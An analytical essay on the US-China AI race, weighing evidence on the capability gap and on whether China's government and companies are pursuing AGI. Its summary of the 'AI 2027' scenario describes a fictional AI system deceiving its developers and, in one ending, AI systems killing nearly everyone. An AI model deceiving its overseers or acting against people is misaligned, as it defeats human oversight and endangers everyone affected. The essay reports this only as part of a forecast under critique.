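In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. Their policy conclusion therefore had better support than the estimate of a two- or three-year gap, and a reader who now rejects the estimate can still accept the conclusion. But the smaller gap leaves American regulators less room for error.

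ChinaTalk applies the argument to two kinds of slowdown. If the United States limited its companies' compute or their use of AI to do AI research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If the companies instead kept developing models but held each one back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead may be too strict, because the lead shrinks more slowly when the follower has fewer new models to learn from.

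The argument has limits. Neither of ChinaTalk's scenarios is a complete halt, and a halt lasting years would eventually end the lead if Chinese developers made any progress. A follower can also steal a model, even if its owner hasn't released it. And China could come to make enough good chips of its own, though Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about later.

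Anthropic believes that if the United States and its allies enforced their chip controls and prevented distillation, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end matches the estimate from compute alone. But preventing distillation would also give Chinese companies more reason to learn to do without it. Some Chinese researchers already doubt the wisdom of relying on American models, and the *Hindustan Times* article suggests that American companies might come to regret cutting them off.

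### What a better forecaster would have known

Reading Chinese would have helped people notice DeepSeek. In July 2024, five months before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves that China had to close the gap between originality and imitation or "forever be a follower". Readers of the interview would have known that he intended to do original research, at a time when most Americans had never heard of his company.

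The mistaken 2023 estimate of a two- or three-year gap came from Chinese AI researchers, so a lack of Chinese sources doesn't explain it. People inside an industry can be too pessimistic about it, perhaps because they see their own failures but only their rivals' successes. Tang Jie of Zhipu has since said that the gap may be widening. The latest measurements give his view some support, but his remark alone would be weak evidence.

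Ding had good reason to expect fast copying. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes him as saying that most Chinese researchers can read English and that nearly all major Western research is immediately translated into Chinese, while little passes the other way. He used this to explain why Westerners misunderstood Chinese AI, but it also meant that a new American method would reach Chinese laboratories almost at once.

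Someone who knew only about chips would have come much closer than two or three years. The Institute for Progress derives a gap of 13 months from compute, which is about twice the real gap. The missing knowledge was about machine learning, specifically how quickly the cost of matching a known result falls. That was harder to judge in June 2023 than it is now, because most of the models behind MIRI's estimate came out later.

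In January 2025, some investors and commentators wrongly took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that China had caught up. They knew that its training run was cheap, but they also needed to know that the published cost left out most of the research, that OpenAI had already demonstrated the approach with o1, and that American companies could use DeepSeek's published methods themselves with ten times the compute.

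## Three influential texts that assume a Chinese drive for AGI

Chinese developers can be six or seven months behind the American frontier even if their government has no plan to reach AGI. Arguments for an American sprint to AGI usually depend on both the small gap and such a plan. Three texts published between June 2024 and April 2025 did much to spread the idea that China has one: an essay series by a former OpenAI researcher, a report to Congress, and a forecast written as a story.

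### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He thought AGI might arrive around 2027 and that AI systems would then speed up AI research until they produced superintelligence. In the essay's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that whoever built superintelligence first could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

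*Situational Awareness* does not claim that China was racing in 2024. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, says the Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that its leaders don't yet fully believe in AGI. It forecasts that "if and when" they did, they would build bigger data centres than the United States could and steal algorithms from American laboratories, which it describes as almost undefended. It predicts that key breakthroughs will leak to the Party within 12 to 24 months.

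Most of his evidence is about China's ability to build AGI. Chinese factories had made chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much for the same performance. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google.

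He has much less evidence about China's aims. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes, then goes through the Party's record, including the camps in Xinjiang, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and the threats against Taiwan. That record is a good reason to fear what the Party would do with superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that the Party is trying to build it.

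The chapter quotes no Chinese leader, plan or scholar on AI. The only outside websites that *Lock Down the Labs* links to more than once are Wikipedia, the US Justice Department, the *New York Times*, RAND and the Verge. English translations of the main Chinese plans had been available for years, so Aschenbrenner could have quoted them without knowing Chinese.

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, Ben Millwood worried that Aschenbrenner had crudely modelled China on the Soviet Union, or perhaps on American expansionism. His impression was that Chinese leaders care mostly about national security, the Chinese people and Chinese territory, and that beyond places like Taiwan they want to dominate others only as far as it keeps them safe. He said he was no expert and had read only summaries of Aschenbrenner's essay, and he wrote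 the post mainly to ask somebody who knew more to contribute.

The complaint is about half right. Aschenbrenner takes most of his comparisons from the Second World War and the Cold War. He writes about the Manhattan Project and Soviet arms control, asks readers to imagine the world's uranium concentrated in Berlin in 1960, and recommends a Soviet defector's book for understanding spy agencies. But his charges against the Party come from Chinese history. He took from the Cold War the idea of a contest between two powers over a single weapon, and he did little to check whether Chinese leaders saw AI that way.

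One commenter who replied to Millwood had spent ten years in China and had lost count of the people who confidently passed on bad information about it. Another quoted a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China, because the Party pushes technology hard, handles crises badly and censors news of accidents. If that is right, a Chinese AGI programme would be more dangerous than an American one, but it does not show that China has such a programme.

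Aschenbrenner's claim that China could compete has held up better than his account of how it would do so. He expected American laboratories to pull far ahead as they stopped publishing, and Chinese developers to get stuck without their secrets once training text ran out. DeepSeek built a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's and published its method. Nobody has publicly shown that China stole a leading American model in the period he named, though a successful theft might well stay secret.

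### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of the queue at every supplier. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

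USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter relevant to the proposal, covers China's wish to lead in AI, its intended military uses of the technology, and its heavy spending on chips. It judges the United States to be ahead in most of what AI development requires. The chapter is not about China's pursuit of AGI, though a reader would expect a proposal of this size to include one that is.

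The Commission, unlike Aschenbrenner, had Chinese documents to draw on, but those it cites are about self-reliance and research funding. The chapter describes the 2017 plan and cites an article by Xi about "chokepoint" technologies, which are products that China has to buy from potential adversaries. Luong (2024), an analyst at CSET, cited Chinese budgets and funding notices in testimony to the commissioners, including a notice for research on "explainable and generalizable" AI methods. Methods that generalise are an ordinary aim in machine learning, and funding research on them is far from a state project to build AGI.

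The chapter also traces China's AI effort to May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese Go player. Ding had pointed out six years earlier that dating the effort from 2017 is a mistake.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, published a critique on the day the report came out. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found that it mentioned AGI only in its recommendation to build it. He also listed technical errors. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled humans would meet the first condition but not the second, so it is unclear when the programme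 would have succeeded.

One commenter objected that such errors don't matter if AGI really is close. That is fair for the product names, since a person can get them wrong and still be right about the danger, but it is a poor defence of the definition, which sets the goal of the whole programme. The errors also suggest that nobody with a basic knowledge of the products checked the draft. USCC was still making similar errors in 2026, when *Two Loops* referred to "ChatGPT-5".

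Lovely is not a China specialist either, and part of his case is weak. He compared the 2017 plan's target for the core AI industry, RMB 1 trillion by 2030, with a forecast of the world AI market, and concluded that the target fell short of dominance. The two figures are not comparable, because the target covers one part of the industry and measures output. The same commenter pointed out that a statement from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. Lovely accepted that it was not the best guide, but replied that the Commission had made the claim, looked for evidence and published none.

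Outsiders can't rule out that the evidence is secret, because the commissioners received classified briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex. The best reason to doubt that secret evidence exists is the way Michael Kuiken, who proposed the recommendation, defended it in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Someone who had seen proof of a Chinese programme would probably have hinted at it instead.

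Kuiken argues for the programme as insurance, and this was somewhat persuasive two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. But the argument would justify the same programme whatever China was doing, so no discovery about Chinese policy could count against it.

The Commission has since moved closer to China specialists' account. In *Two Loops*, it stresses that China's open models and factories strengthen each other, because cheap models spread quickly through manufacturing and their use generates new data. It still presents the rivalry as one that will shape the balance of power for decades.

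*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project, builds on and links to both the Commission's report and Aschenbrenner's essays. It says that China has the talent, the energy and, for now, the chips to be a genuine competitor. However, the two sources offer a recommendation and a forecast, not evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

### The China of "AI 2027"

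Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. None of them is a China specialist. Their scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and they offered it as their best guess about a very uncertain future.

In the story, China's leader at first distrusts software companies and favours manufacturing. By mid-2026, Chinese models are about six months behind and China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore AGI, and he begins to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually merge into one group led by DeepCent, and most new chips go to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

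Because of the theft, DeepCent is only about two months behind when OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them. The Americans must choose between pausing and keeping their lead. In one ending they carry on, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and regain control, but still have to deal with a Chinese AI that serves neither side's people.

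The story comes with supporting papers on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, the goals AI systems might develop, and security. None of them is about Chinese politics, and the leader's change of mind rests on the authors' judgement rather than on Chinese documents. Readers can check the chip forecast more easily than the Politburo scene, which they have to take largely on trust.

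The starting point of "AI 2027" largely fits the evidence. Its Chinese leader, who prefers factories to chatbots, is close to the one in the specialists' accounts, and its six-month gap agrees with most measurements made since. The scenario is less convincing about how easily the state takes control. Ding in 2018 and Lee in 2026, neither writing about "AI 2027", both described a state whose ministries pursue different aims on AI. Their work makes it hard to believe that rival companies would pool their staff, data and chips within about a year because the leader told them to.

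Xi could probably seize the chips. He personally drove the zero-Covid policy, which closed whole cities, and in 2021 regulators brought the country's largest technology companies under tighter control. Getting good research out of people he had forced to work together would be much harder, and the text's schedule leaves little time for setbacks.

The story gives dates, so readers can also compare it with events. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which it begins to do soon afterwards in the story. Officials had even discouraged or delayed imports of some Nvidia chips, apparently to help Huawei, which makes little sense if the government is rushing to reach AGI. Much of the scenario would still be vindicated if centralisation started a year late, but not if it hadn't started by the end of the decade.

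### Predicting a change of mind

The best reply to all these criticisms is that they are about the present. Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027" both assume that China's leaders do not yet take AGI seriously, and predict what they would do once they did. The AI Plus policy is evidence of what those leaders think now, so it doesn't refute either prediction. The Commission can't defend Helberg's remark this way, because the remark was in the present tense, though Kuiken's argument comes close to this reply.

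China's history gives the forecasters some support. The Commission's chapter cites Project 596, the national effort that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, when China was very poor. Chinese leaders had decided that the weapon was essential to the country's survival, and they devoted enormous resources to building it. They might well do the same for AGI if they came to see it that way.

Chinese leaders might see superintelligence as a threat to themselves. Unlike a bomb, it might not do what its owner wants, and a Party that guards its power so closely might conclude that it was too dangerous to build. Aschenbrenner briefly allows that Chinese leaders might decide AI threatens the Party and regulate it heavily, but says he "wouldn't count on it". That is a reasonable attitude for a defence planner, who has to prepare for bad outcomes, but it isn't an estimate of how likely those outcomes are.

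Such a forecast is also hard to refute, since each year without a Chinese AGI drive can count as another year in which the leaders haven't woken up. It becomes testable only if the forecaster says what would wake them. Aschenbrenner gave a list that included dramatic jumps in ability every year, early automation of software engineering, soaring AI revenue, companies worth $10 trillion, trillion-dollar data centres, and a growing consensus that AGI is near. Several of these have arrived or are arriving, and Amodei now says that AI systems do a growing part of the research on their successors. If Beijing still shows no sign of an AGI drive after a few more years like 2026, the forecast will deserve much less weight.

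A Chinese government race for AGI would be hard to hide completely. The government would probably take chips away from Alibaba's and ByteDance's ordinary customers, put one body in charge of the leading laboratories, restrict their researchers' movements, and spend enough to show up in budgets and power station construction. It would also have a strong reason to stop Chinese companies from giving away their best models, which anyone in the United States can currently download.

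Speeches are weaker evidence than any of these actions. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan writes that many of Xi's words on AI remain open to interpretation and that he plans to watch how officials act on them.

The best evidence would come from a case in which China's leaders clearly believed that AGI was close. The forecast that this belief leads to racing would be wrong if they then accepted limits that other countries could verify, and right if they put all the resources they could into building AGI first. If they did race, the specialists who had described earlier policy accurately would have been no help in predicting the change. Until such a case arises, the disagreement is partly about how much a government's past priorities constrain its response to a shock.

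### What companies and lobbyists did with the claim

People with money at stake repeated the claim more often than anyone who had studied it. The fullest account, in Transformer, shows companies using the race to argue for almost any policy they wanted.

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" on a website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's competitive edge over China, and its chief executive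 argued that state laws would let China surge ahead.

OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. The company cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies adopt more AI, and relax copyright limits on training data. Only some of these requests have much to do with how China behaves. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

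The same claim supports opposite conclusions about chips. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own. Unlike an AGI race, this contest for customers has no finish line. Lobbyists gain when the two are confused, because the danger of an AGI race makes the contest for customers sound urgent.

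Some people who spread the claim also profited from it. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, when he made his remark to Reuters, and he later became an under secretary of state. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essays came out. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and by May 2026 it reportedly managed over $1.5 billion. Investing based on a forecast may show sincerity as well as self-interest, and a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. But these interests justify asking for evidence from people who don't share them.

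Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author works as a journalist. Readers might suspect the article of favouring regulation because of this funding, but the foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI, has close links with Anthropic, and funded CSET and RAND, which according to the article helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about beating China to AGI. The author was therefore criticising ideas that her funder had helped to spread, which makes the article more credible on that point. The article doesn't estimate how much effect the lobbying had, and politicians who already distrusted China may have needed little persuading.

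### The missile gap

Lovely compared the Commission's recommendation with the "missile gap", a famous American mistake about a rival's weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to estimate how many missiles it could soon fire at the United States. In August 1958 they concluded that it had the industrial capacity to deploy 500 by 1961 or 1962. Some journalists published higher figures, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

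In 1961 the Soviet Union had four such missiles deployed, and the United States had dozens.

Satellite photographs eventually corrected the error. American U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower did not want to answer his critics by revealing the flights. From August 1960 satellites could photograph far more of the country. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the next month a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was well ahead. The correction came too late to affect the election, and it didn't stop the American build-up, which went on to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

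The comparison fits better in one way than Lovely showed. The 1958 estimate was about what the Soviet Union could build if it chose to. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, chose to build few of his first long-range missiles, which were huge and slow to fuel, and waited for better ones. Analysts were roughly right about the industrial capacity but wrong to assume that the Soviets would use it. Aschenbrenner reasons the same way when he assumes from China's power stations and chip factories that America will face an all-out Chinese AGI effort.

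The comparison fails in other respects, because the missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead, whereas Aschenbrenner and the Commission both said that the United States was ahead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, came closest to echoing the phrase when he told a Washington think tank in November 2024 that the country faced a "compute gap". Whatever he meant by it, later estimates put American computing power at nine to sixteen times China's.

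Chinese AI is also much closer to the American frontier than the Soviet missile force was to the American one, and anyone can confirm this by testing the models. The dispute is over what China's leaders intend, which satellite images cannot show. But satellites could find a data centre the size of the one in "AI 2027", and chip sales and electricity use would give further clues, so a large AGI programme might be easier to detect than the decision to start it.

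Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. China's leaders have made no such boast about AGI, so Americans who believe in a Chinese AGI drive have had to infer it from the country's industrial plans and general ambitions.

The Soviet Union expanded its missile force quickly in the later 1960s, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of this expansion was a response to the American build-up. Anyone who concluded in 1961 that the Soviets were not interested in a large missile force would have been wrong within ten years.

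## Whether China is trying to build AGI

Whether China is trying to build AGI depends on whom "China" refers to. The government has asked for AI in factories and hospitals, and has promised only to explore AGI. Several leading companies say AGI is their goal. Many prominent scientists want it too, though they often expect to reach it by a different route from American companies.

### What the government has asked for

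Premier Li Qiang introduced AI Plus in March 2024, modelling it on the earlier Internet Plus campaign, and the State Council issued the full policy in August 2025. Its targets of 70% AI adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 lead up to an "intelligent society" in 2035, according to the reference site Meta-Guide. China could meet all of these targets with models no more capable than today's. The State Council does not mention AGI or superintelligence in the policy, as Transformer points out.

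The absence of AGI from an industrial policy proves little by itself, because a government with a secret AGI programme would hardly announce it there. The adoption targets are better evidence, because officials who have to raise adoption rates have little reason to use scarce chips on a research goal that nobody has set them. The NDRC, the economic planning body, described AI in similar terms in the *People's Daily*, comparing it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

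Sheehan thinks China's leaders have changed their view of AI little in six years, and that they still ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. In an interview with Thompson, he said that people in the United States judge every accident and every solved mathematics problem by whether it means AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the same news "without the conclusion in mind".

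Sheehan also told Thompson that AI is by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most. Thompson placed the remark under a heading that describes AI as one of China's many technology bets, along with cars and energy, which will mislead readers who remember only the heading. On Sheehan's account, Chinese leaders want AI very badly, but for its uses across the economy.

In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of the government's influential advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target. Loke researches Chinese AI innovation and governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk and isn't a China specialist. He was one of the Cambridge researchers who warned in 2018 about talk of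 an AI race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's best evidence is how Beijing responded after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that the two regard as matching the Western frontier. That success could plausibly have persuaded the leadership to start a national AGI project, but the government instead pushed harder for adoption. The pair also cite an April 2025 law that promised private companies stronger rights, which would be an odd step for a state about to take over its AI industry. They admit that those reforms were at an early stage.

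Such articles may not be independent confirmations. Transformer's article, for example, draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work and on interviews with Sheehan and others who hold similar views.

One apparent counterexample is a speech Xi gave at a Politburo study session in April 2025, in which he urged a nationwide mobilisation for AI. *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, recounts the speech. Xi's stated aim was "self-reliance and self-strengthening", meaning that foreign governments should not be able to cut China off from the technology. China would need that independence for smart factories as much as for an AGI project.

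### "Explore pathways": the Five-Year Plan and a translation problem

The 15th Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2026, does mention AGI. The planners encourage work on AI that handles images and sound as well as text, on software agents, on robots and on swarms, and say that China will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (Qian's translation, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). The sentence sets no date and makes nobody responsible for the work. Qian adds that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that the government hasn't committed to any approach.

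Specialists disagree about whether "AGI" is the right translation of 通用人工智能. Translators at CSET translated it as "general-purpose AI" in one recent text because Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition.

Qian thinks 通用人工智能 could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" in 2017 but no longer can be. In their next sentence, the planners call for "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) as a separate line of work. That would be redundant if 通用人工智能 meant versatile chatbots.

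She is probably right, since general-purpose models have existed for years and nobody needs to explore pathways to something that already exists. But her argument shows only that the planners meant something beyond present models, not that they meant a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, still less superintelligence. The planners may even have liked a term that scientists and ministries could interpret differently.

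The plan's use of the verb "explore" is more informative than its mention of AGI. According to testimony discussed below, the leadership calls in the same plan for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially on chips, so the drafters could have ordered a similar all-out effort on AGI but did not.

### Several races and a large gap in spending

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued in *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) that Chinese developers are competing along different lines from American ones. The next month he expanded on this argument in testimony to a House committee, published by Brookings as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He said Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services.

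He described a race for efficiency, in which Chinese companies try to get more out of each chip. Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory. There is also a race for adoption, which explains why so many Chinese companies give their models away. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. And there is a race to put AI into physical products. The robot maker Unitree says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people steer robots through tasks to produce training data.

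*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries give contradictory results, depending on who was surveyed and what was counted. This is consistent with Chan's account that Beijing wants to lead in AI adoption, but it weakens the common belief that China already does.

Chan also compared spending. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's planned yearly average. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, but comparing that total with Alibaba's spending exaggerates the difference because it sets four American companies against one Chinese company.

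Such figures are weak evidence about what Chinese companies want. Chan attributes the gap largely to export controls and a shortage of capital, and a company can want AGI without being able to pay for it. They are stronger evidence about what the government wants, since it could find the money if it thought AGI was worth almost any price. It has created a $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robotics as one of the main targets.

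### What the companies say they want

Chan acknowledged in his testimony that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI. Such talk has become common. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, where speakers included Zhipu's founder, Moonshot's chief executive and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). By October 2025 Alibaba had publicly embraced superintelligence as well as AGI, according to an NBC News article summarised in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025).

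Some uses of the term "AGI" in China are advertising. An "AGI Bar" has opened in Shanghai and calls itself "all about bubbles". In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian uses the bar to warn that anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI should first define AGI and specify who they mean by "China".

Money is a better test than slogans of whether Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. They may be as ambitious as American companies, but they are still much poorer. When Transformer compared the two in May 2026, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In September Zhipu raised $5 billion in one round and said that about 60% of the net proceeds would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system". DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's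 *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. But at the end of 2025 it had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Qian estimates that leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

The most detailed statement of a Chinese company's aims came from a leak. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent nearly four hours answering potential investors' questions, and in July what appeared to be a transcript spread across Chinese social media. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm it was genuine. A Chinese outlet called elsewhere published 52 of the remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), but warned that some of the wording might differ slightly from the original.

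The transcript is probably broadly accurate. In June, weeks before it spread, a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at an investors' meeting the previous month. State-owned Yicai reported the remarks as his, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. DeepSeek could simply have denied the transcript if it were forged, but within days of the leak it told investors that it was suspending its next funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

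Liang described the way to AGI as a staircase:

1. In 2025 the step was chain of thought, the lengthy reasoning that models like R1 do.
2. In 2026 it was agents, which carry out tasks on a computer.
3. The next is continual learning. A human employee learns a job once and remembers it, while a model needs the whole context again each time, which is why Liang thinks AI can't yet replace employees. He said nobody in the world had found a good method.
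4. After that, models could do everything people can, including developing better AI.
5. Robots come last.

He sees products as by-products of this work. He wants the next model to be useful to DeepSeek's own researchers first, because he thinks that is the fastest way to AGI.

Founders often tell investors about grand missions, but much of what Liang said would put off ordinary investors. He said he would not charge the highest price he could, had no interest in chasing users, and was far from turning fully to commerce. He had also put about 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) of his own money into DeepSeek's first funding round, almost half the total. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* rightly finds his conviction hard to doubt.

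His account doesn't fit well with a state-led drive. He told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek failed. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since he was trying to reassure investors about his finances and the Party could force a small company to do a great deal. Still, if he were running a national project, he would have had other ways to reassure them. He also doesn't sound as if he is racing, since his researchers seldom work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves.

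Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he is "an outlier" in believing that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people suppose. He pointed to the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and to companies that talk about self-improvement when they report their earnings. He thinks Chinese companies are content to follow closely because American companies will deal with the hard safety and security problems first, and the Chinese companies can then borrow the solutions.

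His evidence is mostly what companies say about themselves, and listed companies have a reason to sound ambitious on earnings calls. But what they have been building supports his claim.

### Chinese work on self-improving AI

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published "The Last AI Built by Humans". The paper divides recursive self-improvement into five stages, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At first, an AI system carries out improvements designed by human engineers. Then it chooses how to improve itself, and later it works out what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond one task and later systems inherit it, so a chatbot correcting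 its own answer doesn't count.

The paper lays out a road map but reports no results and gives no timetable. It shows that people at leading Chinese institutions are publicly discussing AGI in the same terms as Americans. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so interest in AGI is not limited to DeepSeek.

Other groups report practical work. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described software that records how an AI agent uses its tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had found over 100 new designs for neural networks in two days, though very few of them may be worth using. MiniMax, which Chinese competitors regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Both figures are the developers' own claims, and neither measures how much faster the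 research went.

By November, laboratory leaders were discussing the idea openly. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs, who writes about AI safety, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would mean they expect machines as capable as people and give little thought to what comes after. That may be true of many of them, though Alibaba's public statements are an exception.

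China is still short of computing power. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the *South China Morning Post*, which first published CNA's article, that Chinese researchers get a lot out of scarce hardware but that the constraints "do still bite". Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

### AGI through robots and the physical world

Qian found that most of the Chinese scientists and executives she studied thought AGI would require AI to learn by acting in the physical world, whereas their American counterparts usually imagine it coming from recursive self-improvement in software, inside data centres.

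Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described how this would work. A developer first builds a "brain" that can handle language and images and judge what is going on around it. The brain includes a world model, a program that predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. The developer then gives it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen, acts, compares the result with its prediction, corrects itself, and tries again. Qian calls this an "embodied closed loop".

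Several distinguished Chinese scientists support the idea. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AI needs bodies to understand the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who pioneered this kind of research in China in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from conversation with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from acting in the physical one. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will ever be enough.

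Such theories are attractive to Chinese laboratories because of their circumstances. China is badly placed if reaching AGI depends mainly on coding and computing power. A slow route through robots and real-world data would make its factories an advantage and give Chinese chips time to improve. Qian thinks that shortages, government priorities and sincere belief have developed together. She doesn't accuse the scientists of inventing a convenient theory, and Zhang Bo, for one, held his views long before the export controls.

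William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET began warning about such alternative routes before ChatGPT was released. In July 2022 they published a study on monitoring China's paths to "general" AI. A later CSET paper on the city of Wuhan describes developers there who want AI to learn from the whole range of human activity instead of from the internet, which contains false information. They expect AGI to emerge from this, and expect to keep improving the systems through a cycle of use and development.

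If the Wuhan developers are right that putting AI into every factory and hospital is a way of pursuing AGI, there is little distinction between adoption and the pursuit of AGI, and AI Plus does not prove that China isn't pursuing it.

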